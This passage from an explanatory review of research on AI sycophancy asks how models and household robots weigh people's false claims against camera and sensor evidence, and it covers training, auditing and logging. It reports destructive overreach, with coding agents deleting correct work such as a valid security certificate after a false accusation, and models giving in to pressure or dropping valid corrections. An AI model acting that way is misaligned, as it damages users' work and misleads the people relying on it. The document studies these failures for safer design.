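Deng and colleagues offer another explanation for what models do when text and images conflict. Vision-language models are usually built on language models trained on enormous amounts of text, and they get far less training on material that combines text with pictures, so they may learn to rely too much on text. Unlike approval-seeking, this would explain why descriptions that nobody claimed to believe could outweigh a photograph.

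None of these accounts neatly explains why a flat statement had more effect than an appeal to authority in the experiments by Islam and colleagues. A model that aims for approval should defer more to someone who sounds certain, and a model that treats the claim as evidence should defer more to someone with authority. Perhaps "I believe" or "as a doctor" marks a claim as somebody's opinion, while a flat statement reads like one of the facts given in the question.

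### What each explanation predicts for a robot

If the robot agrees with false claims mainly to win approval, the resident's presence and mood should affect its response. The robot might say "you're right, it's off" to someone who sounds annoyed, but a note on the hob making the same claim should have much less effect. The robot might also go back to treating the ring as live once the resident leaves the kitchen.

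If the planner gives claims too much weight as evidence, the note, an old log entry or a remark that the microphone picked up from the television could persuade it as much as the resident does. The effect should last after the resident leaves and be stronger for "the engineer says it's off" than for "it's off". Making such a robot less sycophantic could also make it less willing to accept a true correction, as with Opus 5.

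If models simply give text more weight than images, the form of the sensor reading should matter. A planner that receives "front ring, 200°C" as text might be less likely to accept a false claim than one that has to estimate the heat from a picture. Shapira and colleagues found that the models gave particular weight to results returned by a software tool, which suggests that a labelled reading could carry considerable weight against a claim. But for most of the models, a user who merely reported such a result had nearly as much influence as the tool, so a person who says "My thermometer says it's cold" might cancel much of the labelled reading's advantage.

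Designers could easily compare these predictions in a kitchen by presenting the same false claim in the resident's voice, on a label, and in the resident's voice just before the resident leaves the room, and recording each time whether the robot wipes the ring. The causes may also work together. For example, training on people's ratings may be why a model gives a user's claims more weight than a stranger's.

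### When the error reaches actions

A wrong action does more harm than a wrong answer. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied software agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs. In each of 365 tasks, the agent started with correct work that it had either just finished or inherited with a record of why it was right. It then received a false accusation that this work had caused a later problem. The agent never had access to the fact that would settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

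In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. The project's records showed that somebody had approved the certificate and that no replacement existed. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this, removed the certificate anyway and took the site's secure connection offline. Three other models kept the certificate and asked the provider to check.

All 14 models damaged correct work in some runs, from 12.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60% for MiniMax-M2.7. The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the harmful change. The stronger models did damage less often, but they had frequently cited the evidence against the accusation before doing it. Claude Opus 5 had done so in 59% of its damaging runs. As with the forged prescription, models sometimes recognised the evidence but did not act on it.

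The agents' behavior also depended on how the accusation reached them. When the researchers placed it in the project's own files, the agents accepted it and did damage in about 40% of runs. The software used to run the agent also made a difference. Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27% of runs with one program and 43% with another, although it overlooked the evidence about equally often with both.

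A household robot could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it turns the hob off by pressing its power button, confirms that the hob is off and moves into the hallway. A resident then calls out, "You left the hob on!" If the robot goes back and presses the button again without looking, it will turn the hob back on.

Unlike the agents in the study, this robot could settle the question by checking the hob, so it should make the mistake less often if it looks first. The study also included no true accusations, so an agent that never changed anything would have scored perfectly. In a kitchen, that agent would leave a burner on even when the resident correctly said it was on.

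### Typed claims, still pictures and a real kitchen

Most of these tests used typed claims. A typed claim is a reasonable substitute for a correctly transcribed spoken one if the planner receives speech as a transcript. It is a poorer substitute if the model processes the sound directly, because tone of voice might add to the pressure.

In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing spoken claims. They asked five models that accept audio 4,319 questions about recordings, then had a user challenge the answer or suggest another. In one part of the study, a synthetic voice spoke the user's remarks quickly or slowly. They measured how often a misleading remark made a model drop a right answer, and how often a valid one made it correct a wrong answer. Explicitly suggesting a different answer increased the rate of dropped right answers more often than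 it increased the rate of corrections.

The most effective remarks built the false claim into the request, for example by asking the model to analyse a recording "about" something it did not contain. The equivalent for a robot would be "wipe the cold ring", which treats the ring's disputed temperature as settled. But this study used audio recordings as evidence, so it does not show whether a spoken claim would override what a camera shows.

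Still pictures provide less evidence than live sensing. A robot can move closer, measure the ring again or wait to see whether it cools, but a model with a single photograph cannot. The mirror test allowed movement, and it showed that being able to look is not enough if the planner does not use the resulting observations. The studies also differ in whether they included true claims and whether the model had to act.

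| Study | Source of the false claim | What contradicted it | True claims too? | Did the model act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziliotto and colleagues | Developer's instructions | Simulated camera view | No | Yes |
| Deng and colleagues | Description with no named source | Still picture | Yes | No |
| Islam and colleagues | User's typed claim | Still picture | No | No |
| Ahmed and colleagues | User's typed claim, with or without a forged document | Medical scan | No | No |
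| Shapira and colleagues | Typed claim from the user or another source | Model's own knowledge | Yes | No |
| Mao and colleagues | Messages and project files | Saved records or the agent's own checks | No | Yes |
| Yao and colleagues | User's remarks, some in a synthetic voice | Recorded sound | Yes | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Scripted user's typed claim | Text descriptions of rooms | Yes | Yes |

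Only Cheng and colleagues' simulated household tasks combined true claims with actions, and those tasks used no images. None of the eight studies set a person's spoken claim against a live camera.

Small changes to a test can also change the results substantially. Ahmed and colleagues added a note to the models' instructions saying that any documents were synthetic and that no answer would affect a real patient. With one script, the note cut the rate at which Qwen3-VL-8B gave way from 78% to 47%, even in conversations that contained no document. A planner that behaves well in a test it can recognise as artificial may therefore give way more often to a resident at a real hob.

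## Training a robot to weigh claims

A planner's response to false claims comes largely from its training, so different training should be able to change it. The hard part is teaching a robot to reject false claims about the hob without also rejecting true ones.

### How approval training produces agreement

Companies usually train a language model first to predict text, then to imitate example replies, and finally to produce replies that people like. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose between pairs of replies. A second model learns to score replies so that the preferred ones tend to score higher, and the language model learns to produce high-scoring replies.

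Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this stage makes a model agree with false claims more often. They start from two standard formulas:

*chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))*

*new chance of a reply ∝ old chance × e^(β × reward)*

β measures how hard the training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose the hob is on, but raters who think it is off prefer "you're right, it's off" to "the ring is still on" 73% of the time. The agreeing reply then earns a reward 1 point higher. A planner that agreed with 40% of such claims before this stage would agree with 64% afterwards if β is 1, and with 83% if β is 2. A planner that had agreed with only 1% would reach just 2.7% with a β of 1, so the training does most damage where the planner was already unsure. When β is large, a few agreeing replies with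 very high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections earn more on average.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing, just large enough to keep the planner from agreeing with more false claims. Here the penalty would be 1 point, and the planner would still agree with 40% of the false claims. Designers would also have to know which claims were false, since the same penalty on true ones would teach the planner to reject them.

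*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why the habit might persist. A model that cannot represent the difference between approval and accuracy treats approval for a false agreement as evidence that agreeing was accurate. Designers can keep the two apart by using a contact thermometer, rather than the resident's approval, to judge whether the robot was right.

However, approval may not be the main cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These were text models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and larger commercial models could differ.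 Still, changing only the raters' instructions would probably leave much of the sycophancy, because the example replies can also teach a model to agree.

### How resistance turns into stubbornness

The obvious fix is to show a model many false claims and train it to keep its answer. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) tried this with two vision-language models in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, then tested them on yes-or-no questions about images. They measured how often a model dropped a right answer when the user gave a wrong opinion, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when the user gave a right one.

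They compared this plain fine-tuning with a method of their own, Sycophantic Reflective Tuning (SRT). It trains a model to reply in three steps:

1. Describe the image in words.
2. Consider whether the user's remark is misleading or corrective, given that description.
3. Draw a conclusion from both.

The description comes first because models changed their answers more readily when given images than when given text with the same content. GPT-4o, for example, changed 12.4% of its answers with images and 7.5% with text. For the training data, Pi and colleagues took about 30,000 questions from existing collections and had GPT-4o-mini write misleading and corrective remarks, along with the three steps of each reply. Some remarks came with the question and others came after the model had answered.

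| Model | Training | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 34.4% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Plain fine-tuning | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | SRT | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 41.7% | 19.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Plain fine-tuning | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | SRT | 25.2% | 6.6% |

Plain fine-tuning nearly eliminated sycophancy, but only by teaching the models to stick to whatever they had said. SRT kept most of Qwen's willingness to accept corrections, but less of LLaVA's. The second step seems to matter most. Without it, Qwen corrected only 10.2% of its wrong answers. An untrained Qwen asked to follow the steps abandoned 35.1% of its right answers. The extra reasoning raised the time for 1,200 questions from about two minutes to nearly eight, which is still well under a second per question.

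Whether SRT's balance is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. In 77 of the invented kitchens, the camera read "on" and the resident said "off". Suppose that a planner in these kitchens started from the camera's reading and gave way to the resident at Qwen's rates, and that wiping a live ring had a loss of 100 and leaving a cold hob dirty a loss of 1. The total loss would be about 520 for the untrained model, 160 with SRT and 57 with plain fine-tuning. With these losses, a robot that could only accept or reject claims would do better to give way less often. Checking every hob, at a loss of 0.2 each, would reduce the total to about 15, but neither kind of training gave the models that option.

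### Training on good and bad corrections together

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off in text. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer multiple-choice questions. If it was right, a scripted user argued for a wrong answer over three turns, and if it was wrong, the user argued for the right one. GPT-4o-mini wrote an ideal reply to each argument, and the training favoured that reply over Llama's own and the right answer afterwards. One version of the training used only the misleading arguments, while the other, "Holistic DPO", used both kinds.

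On questions about safety, the original model accepted 94% of misleading arguments and 72% of valid corrections. Training on misleading arguments alone cut these rates to 0.7% and 1.2%. Holistic DPO cut acceptance of misleading arguments to 14% and kept acceptance of valid corrections at 70%. On questions of knowledge, though, the model still accepted 74% of misleading arguments after holistic DPO. It had answered only 37% of those questions correctly to begin with, so it often had little basis for telling a good correction from a bad one. A planner that can't read a dial would have the same problem, and more practice with residents' claims would not fix it.

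In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested separately how language models respond to pressure and to evidence. When the model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When the model answered incorrectly, it received a reference note supporting the right answer. On one set of fact-checking questions, training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure made it yield 33 percentage points less often, but also made it correct itself about 50 points less often. Training on both kinds of case made it yield 26 points less often without reducing its corrections. However, across four models and four sets of questions, training on both kinds of case failed to improve both abilities together in seven of 16 combinations.

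Before this training, all four models also corrected themselves less often when the user presented the note as a personal opinion, by 7 to 15 points on average. A robot with this tendency could dismiss good evidence because a resident supplied it.

Part of the trade-off may come from cutting replies short. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction when a model cannot finish its reasoning, but not when it has room to reason. This fits the large effect of the reflection step in SRT.

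### A data set for the hob

To teach a robot when to believe people, designers could record many kitchen scenes and pair each with both a true claim and a false one. A scene with the hob off would appear once with "the hob is off" and once with "the hob is on". A robot that always agreed or always disagreed would then be wrong half the time.

Perfect balance creates another problem. If every scene comes with both claims equally often, the claims provide no information about the hob, and the robot will learn to ignore them. Designers can prevent this by weighting the examples unequally. In the invented kitchens, residents say "off" for 98% of the hobs that are off and 20% of those that are on. So the true and false claims should have weights of 98 and 2 when the hob is off, and 80 and 20 when it is on.

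The sensors must also be wrong in some scenes, for instance because of a greasy lens or a reflection from a steel pan. Otherwise the robot could score perfectly by always following its camera. The speakers should vary in age, accent and manner, and none of these should predict accuracy unless the designers have measured a link. Their positions should also vary, with a person at the hob being right more often than the same person calling from the hallway, so that the robot learns to rely on the speaker's vantage point and not the sound of their voice.

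The way designers construct false claims can reveal which claims are false. If every false claim put the cup somewhere odd, a robot could identify the false ones without looking. For the paired claims in GAVA, Cheng and colleagues matched locations so that each served as the false alternative to the other. Simple rules for guessing the true claim from how the pairs were built were right about half the time, as expected from chance.

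Suppose a resident standing at the hob says "the hob is off" and asks the robot to wipe it. The thermal camera reads the front ring as on, but a pan hides part of it, and many rings in such homes are still hot from recent use. As in the earlier example, there is an 86% chance that the hob is off. The robot could find out for certain either by moving to get a clear view or by checking the dial again.

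| Response | Reward if the hob is off | Reward if it is on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe at once | 0 | −100 | −14 |
| Leave the hob and say why | −1 | 0 | −0.86 |
| Look, then act on the result | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Ask the resident to check the dial, then act on the answer | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Looking earns the most on average, although wiping earns more when the resident is right. Training should also include versions of the scene where each of the other responses is best. If a shelf blocks every view of the ring, the robot should ask. If a clear view leaves only a 0.1% chance that the hob is on, it should wipe without looking again. If the ring is glowing, it should leave the hob alone. The reward should depend on what the robot does, because models sometimes reject a claim in words and then act on it anyway.

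### Orders that contain a false claim

The request "Wipe the cold ring" presupposes that the ring is cold. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard for such requests, using the example of a user who asks to cancel "the" reservation when two match. The agent may act if it has seen that only one fits, if the user has said which one, or if it has disclosed its doubt while the cancellation can still be undone. The last condition would not permit wiping a ring that might be on, because a burn is irreversible. The user's answer is also less informative here, because a resident who says the ring is cold is only repeating the claim, whereas a customer knows which reservation they mean.

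A robot needs training examples in which it declines such orders. A network that turns images and words directly into motion has no example of staying still if everything in its training data ends in a completed movement. Designers could add an output that means "do not move, and explain why", then pair the same order with a cold ring in some examples and a hot one in others. They would need plenty of scenes in which the order is sound, or the robot might learn to refuse whenever somebody describes an object.

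### Learning to update as Bayes' rule prescribes

In the invented kitchens where the camera reads "on" and the resident says "off", the hob is on 49% of the time. If the robot is trained on the hob's true state in each kitchen, it sees this same pair of reports labelled "on" in about half the examples and "off" in the rest. A program that applies Bayes' rule could instead supply the 49% probability, or the best action given that probability, as the training target.

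*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared these two ways of training on a task about flights. A simulated user had hidden preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the user wanted. One copy of the model Gemma-2 9B was trained on the flights the user wanted, and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian program, including those that were wrong because the program still had too little information about the user. The second copy matched the ideal program's recommendation 84% of the time, against 69% for the first. This measure favours the copy trained on the program's recommendations, but the gap suggests that a model can learn more from a teacher's sensible guesses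 than from the right answers.

A teacher like this needs the error rates of residents and cameras. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) avoid that requirement by training a model to be consistent with its own estimates. They ask the model how likely an outcome is, how likely some evidence would be if the outcome were true or false, and how likely the outcome is given the evidence. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate what the last answer should be from the others. One method, BayesSFT, selects the 600 answers closest to the calculated values and trains the model to keep giving them when a user or a third party expresses an opinion. The other, BayesDPO, trains the model to prefer whichever of two possible answers is closer to the calculated value.

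They tried both on a Llama model with only one billion parameters. Before training, attributing an opinion to the user instead of a third party multiplied the model's odds by about 3.2. That factor fell to 1.5 with BayesDPO and 1.1 with BayesSFT. However, when the researchers sampled each answer several times, the total effect of the user's opinion grew after BayesSFT. A robot that follows Bayes' rule perfectly can also make mistakes if its assumptions are wrong. For example, if it assumed that residents never forget to turn off the hob, it could wipe a ring that is still on.

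### Two methods that need no training

Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, asked 13 models whether images showed something morally wrong, then disagreed with each answer without giving any new evidence. On a set of images called Moralise, InternVL3.5-38B abandoned 61% of its right answers and corrected 72% of its wrong ones, so it mostly reversed itself whether it had been right or wrong. Qwen-VL-Max did better, abandoning 17% of its right answers and correcting 50% of its wrong ones. GPT-4o abandoned few right answers but corrected almost no wrong ones.

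One of their two remedies is a prompt that tells the model to reason step by step from what is visible and to ignore disagreement unless the image supports it. With this prompt, Qwen3-VL-2B changed 0.71% of its answers on Moralise, down from 26.98%. But on a second set of images, the larger Qwen3-VL-8B changed 15% of its answers, up from 6.7%.

The other remedy, Pressure-Blind Visual Arbitration, starts when the user disagrees:

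1. Discard the conversation, including the model's first answer.
2. Put the question again with five versions of the image, such as a cropped one and a mirrored one.
3. Take a majority vote, and keep the first answer unless at least three votes are valid and 60% of them agree.

This cut InternVL3.5-38B's rate on Moralise from 65.6% to 7%. Rabby and colleagues do not give error-correction rates for either remedy, so some of the improvement could come from models rejecting valid corrections too. Qwen3-VL-2B had originally answered "morally wrong" to 97% of the follow-up questions, whatever the image showed, so the fall to 0.71% may also partly reflect the removal of that bias. The tests involved moral judgements, which no instrument can check. If a robot were checking a hob, five versions of one photograph would all share the same glare, and permanently discarding the conversation would lose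 whatever the resident knew.

### A learned policy or an explicit rule

A learned policy can use evidence that is hard to write down, such as that "well, it should be off" is a weaker claim than "it's off", or that the speaker has their back to the hob. But its behaviour can change with the wording of a claim, and designers may have to retrain it to change the penalty for a mistake.

An explicit rule outside the model, such as GAVA, gives the same answer for the same numbers, and an engineer can inspect every step. It can also assess each of a person's claims separately. If a resident says "the hob's off and the cloth's in the sink", GAVA's design allows the robot to accept the claim about the cloth while it checks the hob. The rule depends on receiving the right claims and probabilities, though, and it ignores any possibility its designers left out.

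An explicit rule can still be a bad one. *ProcAgent* (2026) describes an assistant that watches a person carry out a procedure and speaks up when they seem to have skipped a step. If the person says they have not, the assistant withdraws the objection and lets them continue. That rule is easy to audit, but it makes the assistant accept every such denial.

The flight experiment offers some evidence for combining the two approaches. Tsvilodub and colleagues extracted each model's internal estimate of the user's preferences and passed it to a program that calculated the best recommendation. The estimates from the copy trained on the true answers contained more useful information than its own recommendations showed. A model may therefore be better at estimating than at deciding, in which case a program should make the final calculation.

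For the hob, a combined system could work like this:

1. A vision-language model reads the dial and the thermal image before it receives the resident's words, so that the claim cannot influence the reading.
2. A language model turns the speech into a claim and notes who made it and from where.
3. A program combines the two using measured error rates and compares the expected losses of wiping, leaving, looking and asking.
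4. The program blocks the arm from wiping unless the hob is almost certainly off, whatever the language model recommends.
5. The language model explains the decision to the resident.

The program cannot detect a mistake in the second step. If the model drops a "not" from the resident's words, the program will calculate correctly, but from a claim the resident didn't make. The robot should therefore repeat the claim to the resident, as the program received it, before taking any action that could start a fire.

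## Auditing how a robot weighs claims

A buyer or an accident investigator needs a way to check whether a robot weighs claims sensibly, even if its designers believe it does. A good starting point is a paired test, which presents the same situation once with a true claim and once with a false one.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose two robots each hear 100 true claims and 100 false ones. Robot A accepts 95 of the true claims and 45 of the false ones, while robot B accepts 55 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones. Both are right 75% of the time, but A is credulous and B is stubborn.

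Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well a robot distinguishes true claims from false ones (its sensitivity) from how readily it accepts claims of either kind (its bias). The theory assumes the robot has some amount of evidence for each claim and accepts the claim if that evidence exceeds a threshold. True claims have more evidence on average, but some false claims have more than some true ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Bias is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages.

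*sensitivity = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)*

*bias = −½ × [z(share of true claims accepted) + z(share of false claims accepted)]*

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.64 and 45% becomes −0.13. Robot A therefore has a sensitivity of 1.77 and a bias of −0.76. Robot B has the same sensitivity but a bias of +0.76, so it needs more evidence than Robot A to accept a claim. If either robot moved its threshold to the midpoint, it would accept about 81 true claims and 19 false ones and be right 81% of the time.

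Accuracy also depends on the share of claims in the test that are true. In a home where 95% of claims are true, A would be right 93% of the time and B only 57%, even though neither's sensitivity or bias would change.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two real models that differ in this way. On a benchmark that tests whether language models use a software tool only when they should, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal accuracy, at 65% and 64%. But Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases. In the researchers' own test of 44 models, larger models within a family generally had higher sensitivity, but size did not determine bias. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had opposite biases, so an auditor should repeat the test after a software update.

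The wording of a question can also create an apparent bias. When Dong and colleagues reversed their questions so that "no" meant the model should act, they found that four of 16 models had seemed biased against acting mainly because they tended to answer "no". An auditor should therefore ask a robot both "Is the hob off?" and "Is the hob on?"

An audit should also use the instructions that the robot will have in people's homes, because a bias score depends on the instructions as well as the model. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% made the models more inclined to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, they gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share.

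### How much bias is right

A bias of zero is best only if both mistakes are equally bad and if true and false claims are equally common. Suppose, as before, that wiping a live ring has a loss of 100 and leaving a cold hob dirty has a loss of 1. If all 200 claims were "the hob is off" and the robots acted on their judgments without looking, A's total loss would be 4,505 and B's would be 545. If the claims were all "the hob is on", the totals would be reversed, because B would ignore 45 true warnings. An audit should therefore score reassurances and warnings separately, because a suitably cautious robot would tend to doubt reassurances and believe warnings, and these biases could cancel out in a combined score.

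Even B does worse on the reassurances than a robot that rejects every claim, which would have a loss of only 100. With stakes this high, the auditor should check that the robot looks at the hob before wiping it.

A hundred false claims are also too few to rule out a rare but serious error. If a robot accepts none of them, its true false-acceptance rate could still be as high as 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an auditor would need to test about 300 false claims and find that the robot accepts none.

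### What existing benchmarks measure

Researchers have already built paired tests of this kind for text. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) contains 600 multiple-choice questions in English and puts pressure on the model by expressing doubt, citing an authority or suggesting a wrong answer, with three wordings for each kind of pressure. It also measures "correction selectivity", a model's ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. The seven assistants tested varied substantially, and models more willing to change their answers were not necessarily more selective. The benchmark has no cameras or robots, but an auditor could use the same measure for claims about a hob.

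Other tests cover only part of the problem. PARROT, a test by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when an authority endorses a false answer. It sorts the results into eight types, including stubborn errors, but the authority never suggests a true answer. Tests that count every changed answer as a failure also penalize valid corrections. *FIGS* (2026) examined 40 answers that SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark, would flag, and found that nine were valid corrections.

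The word "sycophancy" can refer to different behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, found that the benchmark SycEval ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while another, ELEPHANT, ranks it as the least. SycEval tests whether models give in when a user disputes a fact. ELEPHANT tests whether they validate users and accept their framing when giving personal advice. A buyer couldn't tell from either ranking whether a Gemini-based robot would wipe a hob ring that is on because someone said it was off.

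The review also found that 44 of the 70 papers studied models that openly adopt a user's factual error, but only 11 studied models that carry on without correcting one. This gap matters for robots. A robot that hears "wipe the cold ring" and starts wiping a hot one makes the less studied mistake, because it never says that the ring is cold.

### Changing one thing at a time

A paired test measures how well a robot judges claims overall. The auditor can find out what influences that judgment by repeating the same scene with one change.

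| What the auditor changes | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The speaker's accent or age | No change, if the words and vantage point are the same |
| The speaker's stated authority | More weight only if the authority is relevant to the claim |
| The quality of the sensor | More reliance on the person as the sensor gets worse |
| The number of times the speaker repeats the claim | No change, unless the speaker has looked again |

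Voice cloning makes the accent test practical. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) generated the same 40 questions in six English accents, using a male and a female voice for each, with and without hesitations, and played the recordings to three models that process speech directly. In head-to-head comparisons, an AI judge rated replies to the Eastern European accent as less helpful than replies to any other accent. Human raters also ranked them last. The replies were about equally polite across accents, so an auditor who checked only tone would have missed the difference.

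Two of the models transcribed all six accents about equally well, so mishearing probably doesn't explain their results. Asking the models about accents would not have exposed the problem, because they identified the speaker's accent barely more often than chance. But there were only two voices per accent, and something else about those voices might have caused the difference. The study measured how helpful the replies were, not whether the models believed the speaker. An audit of a robot should use several voices per accent and calculate sensitivity and bias for each. It should also test the planner with a correct typed transcript. If the gap disappears, the speech recogniser is the likely cause.

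Age is harder to test with sound alone. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that most of the speech models it tested reliably handled what was said across demographic groups, but that several struggled to recognise elderly speakers as elderly. A household robot can also see the speaker, so the auditor should vary the face as well as the voice.

The auditor has to decide in advance how much a speaker's stated authority should affect the weight the robot gives a claim. An appliance engineer's word may deserve more weight than a guest's about a faulty switch, but not about whether there is a cup on the table. Models often give authority too much weight. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) had people with different levels of stated expertise endorse answers. When the endorsed answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on medical questions fell by 2 percentage points at the lowest level of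 expertise and 36 at the highest. When the endorsed answer was right, accuracy rose with expertise. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) likewise found that models challenged false statements less often when they were attributed to a textbook than to a friend. A test with both true and false claims can show whether stated authority helps the robot judge better or only makes it agree more.

The auditor can test how sensor quality affects the robot's estimates by smearing the lens, dimming the lights or adding a known error to the thermal camera's readings. A robot that has been told its camera is less reliable should change its estimate by about as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. The auditor should also run the test without telling the robot about the fault, to find out whether it detects the fault itself.

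### Repeating a claim without new evidence

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models with their reasoning turned off. A scripted user asked a question, then pushed the same answer for three more turns without giving evidence. Repetition alone led the models to adopt the user's answer in 15% of conversations. Adding bad arguments or emotional appeals did not raise that rate.

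The difficulty of checking the claim mattered much more. The models gave in on 1.3% of simple facts, 6.4% of puzzles where a single clue disproved the user's answer, and 29.7% of puzzles that required combining many clues. On the hardest puzzles, they gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve them, but only 3.5% when they could. An auditor should therefore first test whether the robot can read the hob when nobody makes a claim.

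The models also endorsed the user's view in 77% of conversations about personal choices. A robot is usually right to agree with a person about which cup they prefer, so the audit should leave such cases out of its credulity score.

The effect of repetition also varies between models. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), repeating statements made Qwen2.5-7B rate them as more truthful, but had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano. Qwen also rated repeated statements as more important and more interesting, so repetition may have raised its ratings in general. An auditor can check for this by repeating an irrelevant remark as often as the claim.

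### Scoring what the robot does

The audit also needs to record the robot's movements because, as the mirror test showed, a robot can say the right answer and still act on the wrong one.

*Says Left, Reaches Right* (Palnitkar and Kurdydyk, 2026) studied a robot model that writes a short plan before it produces movements. Editing the model's internal signals changed the side named in 88% of the plans that named one, but redirected none of the 35 reaches tested. The edits were artificial, and the researchers did not run the movements on a robot. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a written plan as evidence of what the arm will do.

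Failing to finish a task does not prove that the robot rejected the claim behind it. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight robot models on pairs of simulated tasks, one possible and the other based on a false premise, such as an object that wasn't there. OpenVLA completed 79% of the valid tasks and 22.5% of the original goals when the premise was false. But when it failed a false-premise task after completing the valid version, its arm had still moved, on average, most of the way towards the original target. The other seven models behaved similarly.

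Telling the models to check the premise first did not reliably help. With this instruction, π0-FAST's completion rate fell by 21 percentage points on false-premise tasks, but also by 39 points on valid ones. An auditor who tested only false premises would have recorded an improvement. For the hob, the test should measure how close the cloth gets to the ring, and should count a refusal as deliberate only if the robot can wipe the hob when it is cold.

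The auditor should count unresolved claims separately. Otherwise a robot could score perfectly while leaving half the claims undecided, as one version of GAVA would have. The auditor should report how many true and false claims the robot accepted, rejected and left open. The auditor should also report what the robot did while a claim was open, because leaving it open is harmless if the robot waits in the hallway but not if it keeps wiping.

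### What the robot should record

To explain why a robot made a particular mistake in somebody's kitchen, an investigator needs records of that decision, because test results do not explain individual mistakes. The records should include the audio as well as the transcript, since a transcript alone cannot show that the speech recogniser dropped a "not". They should also include the sensor reading, its confidence and the image it was based on. All of these need timestamps from the same clock, because a stove ring that was hot at 12:04 may have cooled by 12:20.

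The log must also record how much weight the robot gave each source. If a program combined the sources, the log can list the prior probability and error rates it used. A neural network has no such values to list, so the robot can instead save the network's version, instructions and complete input. An engineer can then rerun the decision without the claim and measure how much the claim changed it.

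Finally, the log should contain the movement commands and the outcome, preferably measured by an independent instrument such as a contact thermometer. Without the outcome, nobody can tell whether a claim the robot accepted was true. In the Austin case, a record of the car's estimate before and after the agent's "No" would show whether the car had detected the school bus's signals.

Driverless car companies already record much of what their remote staff do. Interiano told Senator Markey that Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the remote-assistance software, and that it links the session to that person. The other companies described similar records in their replies.

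| Company | What it records | Review or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Each session | Safety analysis after a crash during a session |
| May Mobility | Every proposal from staff, and their screens | Does not keep the raw data stream after the session |
| Motional | Remote interactions | Staff cannot see or hear inside the car |
| Nuro | Every remote interaction | Reviews records for safety |
| Tesla | All remote actions | Audits selected sessions every week |
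| Waymo | Every interaction | Regular audits, and an outside audit of the programme in 2025 |
| Zoox | Every input from staff | Keeps records in case they need review |

None of the replies mentions whether the records show how much a person's answer changed the vehicle's own estimate. An outside certification company, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's training and working practices, but the reply does not mention a test of how Waymo's cars respond to false answers.

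In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a more general record. They argued that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, that continuously stores sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. This would capture decisions made without a remote worker, but in a home it would also record much that has nothing to do with the robot.

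### The privacy cost of recording a home

A robot's microphone in a kitchen picks up arguments, medical conversations and the voices of visitors who never agreed to be recorded. Motional, a robotaxi company, can protect its passengers' privacy by giving remote staff only the outside cameras, because their questions are about the road. A household robot can't as easily keep private conversation out of its audit records, because the claims it has to record are spoken by people in the room.

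The record of mistakes is sensitive too. A relative or an insurer could take a list of the times an older resident wrongly said the hob was off as a sign that the resident's memory is failing. The resident needs access to the list to correct it, but that doesn't mean everyone in the household should see it.

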